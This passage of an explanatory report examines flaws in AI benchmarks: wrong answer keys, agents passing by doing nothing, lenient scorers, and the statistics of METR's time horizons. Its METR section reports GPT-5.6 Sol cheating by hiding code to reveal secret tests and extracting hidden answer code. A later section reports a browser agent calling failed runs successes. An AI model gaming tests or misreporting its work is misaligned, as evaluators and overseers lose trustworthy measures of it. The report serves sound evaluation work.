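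Still, there are good reasons to take the audits seriously. Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI published its findings, and for a different reason. OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation, and its contamination results included one of its own models. The Pylint and SymPy examples come from public code, so anyone can check them.

The conflict of interest matters more for borderline cases, such as whether a competent programmer could have inferred an unstated requirement. The engineers were stricter than OpenAI's researcher, so the company's own staff didn't inflate the estimate. But OpenAI trained the engineers, defined the fault types and used a filter to choose which tasks they saw. An audit by someone without a competing model would be a better check on the 30% than more reviewers chosen by OpenAI.

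### FrontierMath's error rate, from 5% to 42%

Epoch AI's FrontierMath uses answer keys instead of tests. Mathematicians wrote its 350 original problems. The 300 in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 50 in Tier 4 are at research level. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a large integer or a symbolic expression. It gets one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. This format makes lucky guesses very unlikely and needs no judge, but a problem with a wrong key looks just like a problem that is too hard for the model.

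Early checks suggested that errors in FrontierMath were rare. Epoch AI had a random subsample of problems reviewed a second time and found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave an original error estimate of 7%, covering fatal ambiguities in the problem statement, mistakes in the answer key and faults in the answer-checking script. At that point Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but allowed for 10% to be cautious.

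Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three errors that were corrected in January 2026. The checking script for one Tier 4 problem was wrong, and five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 turned out to have the right answer. Another Tier 4 problem was misstated. Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two solved it. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. The third error was in a public sample problem, where several models had correctly answered the question as written.

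On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. The corrected version came out on 12 June, after a human review. The counts below are from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
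| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", but doesn't say how many were in the problem statements, the answer keys or the checking scripts. *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, a 2026 paper that cites both announcements, also attributes the final numbers to the human review. The reviewers counted more errors than the AI had flagged, so either the AI missed some or the reviewers included less serious ones.

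Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the early estimate of 1 in 20. If 42% of problems had errors, a random sample of 20 would contain one flawed problem or none about once in 3,500 draws. The earlier reviewers must have overlooked most of the errors or counted only the worst, unless the problems added later were far less reliable. They could easily have overlooked errors, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days. OpenAI makes a similar point about code, saying that better models reveal faults that people could not practically have found at that scale.

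### How far the scores moved

Epoch AI reports that models rank similarly on the new version, but that all scores are higher. Claude Fable 5 led at the release with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

Scores for the same model on both versions are harder to find. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied that draws on a secondary leaderboard, gives GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score as 35.4% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one. It attributes most of the rise to the corrections, because the model had not changed.

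The corrections can't easily explain such a large rise. A score of 35.4% corresponds to 17 of the 48 old private problems. The new version has 41 private problems, at most 12 of them corrected. In the best case, all 17 earlier successes were on unchanged problems and GPT-5.5 also solved all 12 corrected ones. That would give it 29 right answers, or 71%, which is still slightly below the reported score.

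A more realistic calculation assumes that GPT-5.5 solved the corrected problems at the same rate as the 29 unchanged ones. Seventeen out of 29 is 59%, so its new score would also be about 59%. The remaining 14 points probably come from chance or differences in how the two runs were set up. Digital Applied warns that the figures were reported at different times and have wide margins of error.

Wrong answer keys may also have misled Epoch AI about what models could solve. In October 2025 it ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and added results from other models. Together, the models solved 165 of the problems (57%) at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that the total would stay below 70% however many more runs it added. It then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and the model solved none of them. After allowing for errors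 in 10% of problems, Epoch AI concluded that about 20% were out of reach for the models of the time.

That left 125 unsolved problems, and the later audit corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers. The two groups needn't be the same, since models probably matched the official answer on some faulty problems, and some sound problems must have been too hard. But many of the unsolved problems may have had no answer that the checking script would accept, in which case further attempts would also have failed.

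### Questions chosen because models failed them

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a test of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions on dozens of academic subjects as a response to older tests on which models already scored above 90%. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and a group of experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

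Humanity's Last Exam included a question only if leading models failed it, which favours questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and that models solve 80% of the sound questions but never match a wrong key. The filter removes 760 sound questions, leaving 190 sound and 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. If the models solved 90% of the sound questions, it would rise to 34%. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

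FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, checked these subjects itself and estimated the error rate at 18%, or 25% under a stricter rule closer to FutureHouse's. Experts can disagree about a research question without either side being careless, so some of these answers are better described as disputed than wrong. Disputed answers are still unsuitable for an answer key, because a model can lose the point for a defensible answer.

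The errors extend beyond chemistry and biology. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026), experts regraded the exam's physics questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%. On three other physics benchmarks, built from public sources, the experts attributed 148 of 152 audited cases to errors in the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. The main source of error on two of these benchmarks was a rule-based grader rather than the questions.

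Gains of this size partly depend on which answers auditors check. If they examine only answers that the grader marked wrong, they will find correct answers that it rejected and raise the score, but they won't find wrong answers that it accepted. For a fair correction, they would also need to examine a random sample of answers marked right.

### Why wrong keys matter most near the top

The effect of wrong keys on a score is simple to calculate:

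score = a × (1 − w) + m × w

Here a is the system's true accuracy, w is the share of questions with a wrong key, and m is how often the system gives the same wrong answer as the key. The table assumes that 10% of keys are wrong, that the wrong keys are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, and that the system's answers never match a wrong key.

| True accuracy | Score | Answers marked wrong, per 1,000 | Of these, actually right |
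|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 550 | 50 (9%) |
| 80% | 72.0% | 280 | 80 (29%) |
| 96% | 86.4% | 136 | 96 (71%) |
| 99% | 89.1% | 109 | 99 (91%) |
| 100% | 90.0% | 100 | 100 (100%) |

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, they lower the score of a system that is right half the time by five points, and most of its recorded failures are real. A perfect system can't score above 90%. Improving a system's true accuracy from 96% to 99% removes three quarters of its real mistakes but only a fifth of its recorded failures. A developer who studies the failures of a system this accurate to find out what it still can't do will mostly find errors in the key.

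This also helps explain why errors can go unnoticed for so long. When FrontierMath was new, every model scored below 2%, so even a very large share of wrong answer keys could have lowered a model's score by only a point or two. Wrong keys that affect all models alike also shrink the differences between models without reversing them, so rankings can stay the same, as they largely did on FrontierMath.

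A score above the ceiling needs an explanation. If 10% of the keys are wrong and a system scores 94%, it must have matched at least 40% of the wrong keys. It may have memorised the key, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. The estimated error rate may also be too high, or include faults that don't prevent a correct answer from passing. GPT-5.2's success on 31 nearly impossible tasks also needs an explanation, and in that case OpenAI found direct evidence of memorised material.

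FrontierMath provides another way to check for memorised answer keys. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 old private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on those problems with its results on the rest. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

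The corrected problems allow a sharper test of whether a model has memorised the answer key. Where Epoch AI changed the official answer, a model that had memorised the old key would tend to give the old, wrong answer. A single match would prove little, because the model could reach the same wrong number through the same faulty reasoning. But many matches with old answers, particularly large integers that the model can't derive when asked to show its work, would be strong evidence that it had seen the key.

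## τ-bench and other agent tests that give credit for work not done

When an answer key is wrong, systems mostly lose points they earned. In many agent tests, by contrast, an agent can pass without doing the work. A well-documented example is τ-bench, the 2024 test of customer-service agents on which Li's judges reversed a ranking. A language model plays the customer, and the agent responds using a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The original benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

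τ-bench uses end-state scoring. When the conversation is over, the harness compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain a required piece of text, such as a number the customer asked for. The agent can take any route to the right result, and the harness doesn't need a judge.

In one airline task, the customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids changes to these tickets and allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The ticket is less than a day old, so the agent should cancel it and book a new one. If the customer had booked a week earlier, the agent should have refused, and the correct final database would have been the same as the original.

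### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench deliberately includes requests that the agent must refuse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent that returns nothing passes these tasks, although it never looks up a ticket or reads the policy. It scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, lower than the do-nothing agent. The tasks that the do-nothing agent passes require no text, so an agent can fail them only by altering the database. The GPT-4o agent must therefore have made changes it should have refused to make in some of those tasks, even if it solved none of the others.

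A second trivial agent, which outputs the entire database, scored 40% and 9.6%. It also passes tasks that require some text but no change to the database, because its output contains every possible answer.

Zhu and colleagues describe the airline result as a 38% overestimate of performance. That is true of the do-nothing agent, but an agent that looks up the ticket, reads the policy and refuses has earned its pass. The score doesn't distinguish between the two. An agent that scores 56% has passed 28 of the 50 tasks. Of the 31 tasks that do require a change, it could have solved as few as 9 (29%) if it passed all 19 no-change tasks, or as many as 28 (90%) if it passed none of them.

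τ-bench results often include the share of tasks that an agent passes k times in a row. This stricter measure makes the do-nothing agent look better by comparison, because it scores 38% for any k, while the score of an agent whose results vary between attempts falls as k rises.

Princeton University's leaderboard for these tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists 26 results. The best is 56%, and 13 are below 38%, the score for doing nothing. Three of those 13 are at 36%, which is only one task short, and that gap means little because each result comes from a single run. The other ten are at 32% or lower.

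Tasks that require real work can also end with no net change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) examined 206 tasks from STATE-Bench, a Microsoft benchmark, in which the agent has to modify records. In nine of them, the records end up as they started. On those nine tasks, a check of the final state alone would pass an agent that did nothing.

### What the maintainers changed

τ-bench had ordinary errors too. According to Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys and contradictions with the policy. A companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives results for the other 26, and adds that some faulty tasks referred to past dates that made the requested action impossible. Removing tasks with wrong keys doesn't necessarily remove the ones that reward inaction, so an evaluator would have to measure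 the do-nothing score again on the 26.

*SABER*, a 2025 Amazon study by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, separated the actions that change records from those that only read them. Each additional deviation in a record-changing action cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and 96% on the retail tasks. End-state scoring probably explains part of this effect, since a wrong lookup doesn't lower the agent's score unless it leads to a wrong change or a wrong answer.

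Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released a revised version in March 2026. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement says the revision corrects expected actions, resolves ambiguities and tightens the scoring. The announcement credits audits by Amazon and fixes from Anthropic. Future AGI, a software vendor, puts the number of task fixes at more than 75.

*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that 112 of the 114 retail tasks now combine the database check with a judge that checks a list of statements about the conversation. For 72 of these tasks the list is empty, so the judge adds nothing. The airline tasks still use the database check and the required text, so an agent that does nothing will still pass any airline task where the right outcome is no change and no text is required. Sierra's announcement gives no do-nothing score for the revised tasks. The revision also changed some tasks without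 changing their identifiers, so old and new scores are not comparable.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues propose two conditions for a sound benchmark. The first, task validity, means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. A task fails this condition if it is impossible or has a shortcut. The second, outcome validity, means that the scorer records a success if and only if the agent solved the task. A scorer fails this condition if it rejects correct work, as some SWE-bench tests do, or accepts wrong work.

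The paper combines these two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, with standards for reporting in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which it applies to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The line between the two conditions isn't sharp. The paper uses τ-bench's do-nothing agent as an example of failed task validity, but its detailed assessment gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and deducts the points under outcome validity. If τ-bench were counted as failing task validity, the total for that condition would be eight.

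The table gives some of the other findings.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Use copies of websites | Lenient text matching and an unreliable judge | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | Write programs for graphics chips | Test inputs vary too little | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair code | Tests miss important cases | Wrong patches pass on about 5% of tasks |
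| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operate a web browser | Live websites changed after release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

WebArena includes a question about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The answer in the key is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge accepted it.

KernelBench compares an agent's program with a reference program on random inputs. For some tasks, the inputs don't affect the result. One such task computes the mean of a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one. The mean depends only on the length of the list, so a program that ignored the numbers could still pass. To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers had o3-mini write harder tests, checked them by hand, and reran a published collection of programs.

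The SWE-bench finding concerns incorrect patches that pass the tests, which OpenAI's audit could barely detect. In one task, a plotting library had to handle missing values when fitting a curve to two columns of data. The test removes values from the same rows in both columns, so a patch that raises an error when only one column has a gap still passes, although it doesn't solve the problem.

The 28-point underestimate reported for OSWorld looks like an upper limit. Changes to websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%), but the agent's Chrome score would be 28 points too low only if it would otherwise have solved all 13.

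The most extreme result was on SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, where an agent could score 100% without solving any task. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported near-perfect scores on most of eight agent benchmarks, also without solving the tasks. Both results came from deliberate tests of the scoring. But an agent may also find a shortcut by itself during an evaluation, and evaluators then have to decide how to count the run.

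### Repairing CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known weaknesses. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The scorer checked the database log for the pause command, which appears there even if it never runs. This error inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

Another attack succeeds if the agent gets the web application to contact a forbidden server. In trial runs the agents passed this check consistently, which suggested a bug. The researchers found that the agents could reach the server directly, without going through the application. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10%.

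Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement, which the paper summarises as a 33-point reduction in overestimation. But Zhu had helped to build CVE-Bench, so the result shows how much a checklist can help people who know a benchmark well, and an outsider might find fewer problems.

### Credit for flaws that don't exist

EVMbench tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 in partnership with the investment firm Paradigm. *Introducing EVMbench*, OpenAI's announcement, puts the number of vulnerabilities at 117. In the detection tasks, an agent gets credit for findings that match these vulnerabilities.

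OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the list in March and concluded that at least four of the flaws marked "high severity" can't be exploited. All four are in contracts for a blockchain called Tempo:

- An attacker supposedly drains a pool by calling its withdrawal function again before the first call finishes. Each nested call still reduces the attacker's balance, and the whole transaction fails if the balance runs out.
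- An attacker supposedly reuses a signed payment voucher on another network. The signature is valid only on the original network.
- A subtraction supposedly goes below zero and wraps around to a huge number. The version of the programming language in these contracts stops the transaction instead.
- A trader supposedly cancels an order twice and gets two refunds. The first cancellation erases the owner's address, and the second can't proceed without it.

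Agents gain credit for reporting these four flaws and lose it for correctly dismissing them. If every vulnerability counts equally, four out of 117 can move a detection score by at most 3.4 points. That could change the ranking of agents with close scores, but it doesn't discredit the benchmark as a whole. The total error rate is unknown because OpenZeppelin looked only at audits from after August 2025 and doesn't say how many entries that covered. It chose those audits because the tested models were less likely to have seen them in training.

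OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its arguments are specific enough for other specialists to check against the code. OpenAI and Paradigm don't appear to have replied publicly. OpenZeppelin recommends that every listed flaw come with a working exploit that others can reproduce. If its analysis is right, this requirement would have exposed all four errors.

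### The agent's own report

An evaluator could avoid building a scorer by asking the agent whether it succeeded. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher working alone tested how reliable such reports are. A browser agent attempted each of four short tasks, including logging in to a website, 20 times with Mistral Small and 20 times with gpt-oss-120b. After each of the 160 runs, the harness checked the page against a success condition that the researcher had fixed in advance and hidden from the agent.

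The agent never reported a failure. By the harness's check, it succeeded in 64 runs and failed in 91 that it reported as successes. In the other five, it reached the step limit without finishing. The researcher overlooks these five in describing every failure as a reported success. As a scorer, the agent's report had 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, so it gave no information about which runs had worked.

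Two of the four tasks account for 77 of the 91 false reports, and the agent failed 77 of 80 runs on those two. Such a high failure rate on short tasks could mean the success condition was wrong, in which case some of the reports were true. Running a known correct solution through the same check would show whether the condition was wrong.

The researcher also interrupted the login task by clearing the browser's cookies and reloading the page. Mistral Small detected that the login page was back and reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. Agents may be more likely to report failures that are visible to them, but this test covered only one model and one task. The researcher built the harness, ran the tests and checked the results without outside review.

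Failure rates can also vary widely between sessions. In a separate series of 89 login runs, Llama 3.3 70B failed while reporting success 38% of the time. It typically logged in, clicked the logout link and then reported that it had finished. The rate ranged from 10% to 60% in individual sessions.

### Four controls to run first

Evaluators can find many of these faults before they test a real agent by running controls whose correct scores they already know. The first two controls take almost no effort to run, yet nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had no reported result for a trivial agent.

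| Control | Expected score | Faults it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty agent, which does nothing | 0%, or the share of tasks where inaction is right | Tasks that reward inaction, scorers that accept an empty reply |
| Random agent | Close to 0%, or the known rate for guessing | Answers that are easy to guess, checks that an arbitrary change can satisfy |
| Known correct solution | 100% | Impossible tasks, wrong answer keys, broken environments, tests that reject correct work |
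| Known wrong solution | 0% | Tests that miss mistakes, judges that pass nearly everything |

An agent that does nothing can score above zero on a sound test, because an airline's agent does need to refuse some requests. Designers can report scores on those tasks separately. They can also pair each impossible request with a possible one that looks almost the same, such as requests to cancel tickets booked 27 and 21 hours ago under a 24-hour cancellation rule, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then score zero.

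Running a random agent reveals tasks whose answers are simple enough to guess. Some τ-bench tasks require only a text answer such as "4", which an agent can produce by luck. The agent that outputs the whole database is a stricter control because its output contains every answer.

Rerunning a known correct solution is particularly good at revealing tasks that have stopped working. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 43% of the 28 had faults caused by changes in outside software or websites. Low-cost AI auditors agreed poorly on which tasks had this problem (kappa of 0.21 to 0.41), so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions. But a reference solution won't expose tests that fit it too closely. The human fix for the Pylint task passes the tests that reject other correct fixes, so this check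 needs a second correct solution, written independently.

The wrong solutions used to test a scorer should cover several kinds of error. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces a benchmark of business workflows in which reviewers ask whether the scorer rejects missing, wrong and extra effects. For a flight change, these could be no new booking, a booking on the wrong flight, and the right booking plus a cancellation that nobody requested. Zhu and colleagues found that OSWorld checks only the parts of the system relevant to each task, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass.

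If a scorer is tested with one wrong solution to each of 50 tasks and rejects them all, its false-accept rate for comparable mistakes is probably below 6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That limit doesn't apply to subtler mistakes, so the wrong solutions used in the test should be close to right.

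## METR's time horizon and the problem of too few tasks

A test with only 50 wrong solutions leaves a scorer's false-accept rate uncertain. Agents' scores are uncertain in the same way, because a benchmark contains only a small sample of the tasks an agent might face. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, has this problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon. By 2026 the best agents could do most of METR's tasks, and few were hard enough to show the limits of the agents' abilities.

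### From human time to a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails.

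METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon.

METR estimates h at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The model's published 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes implies a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve gives the model a 91% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task.

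The time horizon describes how difficult the work is, and agents usually finish that work much faster than people do. It applies only to work like METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can grade. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Thirty-one long tasks

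The version of the task set that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks. Thirty-one of them take people 8 hours or more, and only 5 take 16 hours or more. METR measured human times for just 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

Only tasks that a model fails can set an upper limit on its time horizon. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and that the 95% interval around its estimated 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

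The right-hand side of Opus 4.6's fitted curve is mostly an extrapolation because the tasks are too short. The January set has no task longer than 30 hours, and at that length the curve still predicts a 37% success rate. The predicted rate drops to 10% only for tasks that take a person about 470 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks.

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" appears to reflect METR's view that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, since the interval itself starts well below 16.

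*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different version of the measure, based on questions that OpenAI's model must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The model did so well on the available questions that the fit put its horizon at 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all scored at 0%, reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. The added scores are guesses, so 19 minutes isn't a measurement either, but the drop shows how much the estimate depends on whether hard, long tasks are included.

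### A mistake in the curve

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its fitting software, which had been penalising steep curves and so making every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

METR (2026) then tested how much other reasonable choices would change its time-horizon estimates. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the set.

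| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None, after the March correction | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Adjust for those errors and leave out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the model's record is better than its actual results, yet its horizon falls by a quarter. This happens because the fit heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance on an easy task and the model fails, that one result makes the fit much worse. A shallower curve reduces the penalty because it predicts less success on easy tasks, but it also predicts more success on very long ones. Without the easy failures, the curve can be steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter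 task length.

The drop without public tasks comes almost entirely from five tasks that METR took from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and its predecessor never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the result just shows how much a few tasks can influence a horizon.

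The adjustment for human times is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that look longest, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. It couldn't rule out that the adjustment would lower those horizons by anywhere from zero to 60%.

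Every value in the table lies within the original interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR concludes that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. That is probably right for these changes, but with the next model, a scoring decision could move the estimate outside the interval.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

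METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it dropped them or counted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The interval for the 11.3-hour estimate contains neither of the others because it accounts for chance differences in tasks and attempts under one scoring rule, but not for uncertainty about the rule.

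Each rule also rests on a different assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with solving a task when it may only have found the answer. Dropping such runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

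For some tasks, an evaluator could close the loophole and run the model again, as Zhu and colleagues did with CVE-Bench. METR says the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check, but a run can still count as a success if nobody notices the cheating.

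METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This judgement may be correct, but METR based it on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities, not on the time horizon. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

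### The error in a pass rate

METR's intervals are unusually complicated because they describe a point on a curve. The uncertainty in an ordinary pass rate is easier to calculate. If the tasks are independent and a system passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of tasks from the same source. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If a system passes 80% of 30 tasks, the standard error is 7.3 points and the interval is about ±14 points. Halving that interval requires four times as many tasks.

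In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended that evaluators routinely report such errors. His formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the averages of large samples follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) objected in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that many specialised benchmarks are too small for the theorem to apply. They found that confidence intervals based on the normal distribution are usually much too narrow on small test sets.

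If a system passes all of 5 tasks, p × (1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives an error of zero. Yet a system that fails 45% of the time would still pass 5 out of 5 about once in 20 tries. METR's January set has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so even a perfect record on them would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The next table compares the normal interval with the Wilson interval, one of the standard alternatives for small samples.

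| Tasks passed | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 24 of 30 | 66% to 94% | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 84% | 76% to 83% |

The choice of formula for the confidence interval hardly matters at 500 tasks, and for a score of 80% it makes only a small difference at 100 tasks. The normal-approximation interval is less reliable near 0% and 100%. A system with a true success rate of 95% has a 21% chance of passing all 30 tasks in a 30-task test, and the interval then contains only 100%. For such a system and test, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 78% of the time.

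Bowyer and colleagues' objection therefore applies to Miller's approximation on small sets, but Miller's advice to report uncertainty still holds. An evaluator can follow both papers by using a small-sample interval. The same caution about the approximation applies to the small gold sets that developers use to validate auditors.

Claims of near-perfect reliability need far more tasks than most agent benchmarks have. A system has to pass about 300 independent tasks without a failure before we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. METR says that measuring a 99% time horizon would also take about 300 varied tasks for each range of task lengths. Fewer than 1% of the tasks could have wrong answer keys. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would have an estimated 99% horizon of zero.

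### Shared tasks and related tasks

Comparing two systems takes more tasks than measuring one, because both scores contain error. Suppose an old version of an agent succeeds 70% of the time and a new one 75%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If each version gets its own independent tasks, the number needed for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

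The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number, because tasks that are easy for both or too hard for both don't show which version is better. Suppose both pass 65% of the tasks, the new version alone passes another 10%, and the old version alone passes another 5%. Then only 15% of the tasks separate the two, and about 460 shared tasks are enough.

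The saving depends on how closely the two systems' results match. Miller found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. An evaluator would need roughly 870 tasks at a correlation of 0.3 and 380 at 0.7. Even 380 is more than four times the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. With τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

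METR's move to new evaluation software shows why pairing is useful. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with the old software (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with the new (interval 39 to 150). The intervals largely overlap, but when METR compared the scores task by task, o3 did significantly better with the old software. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two systems perform equally well.

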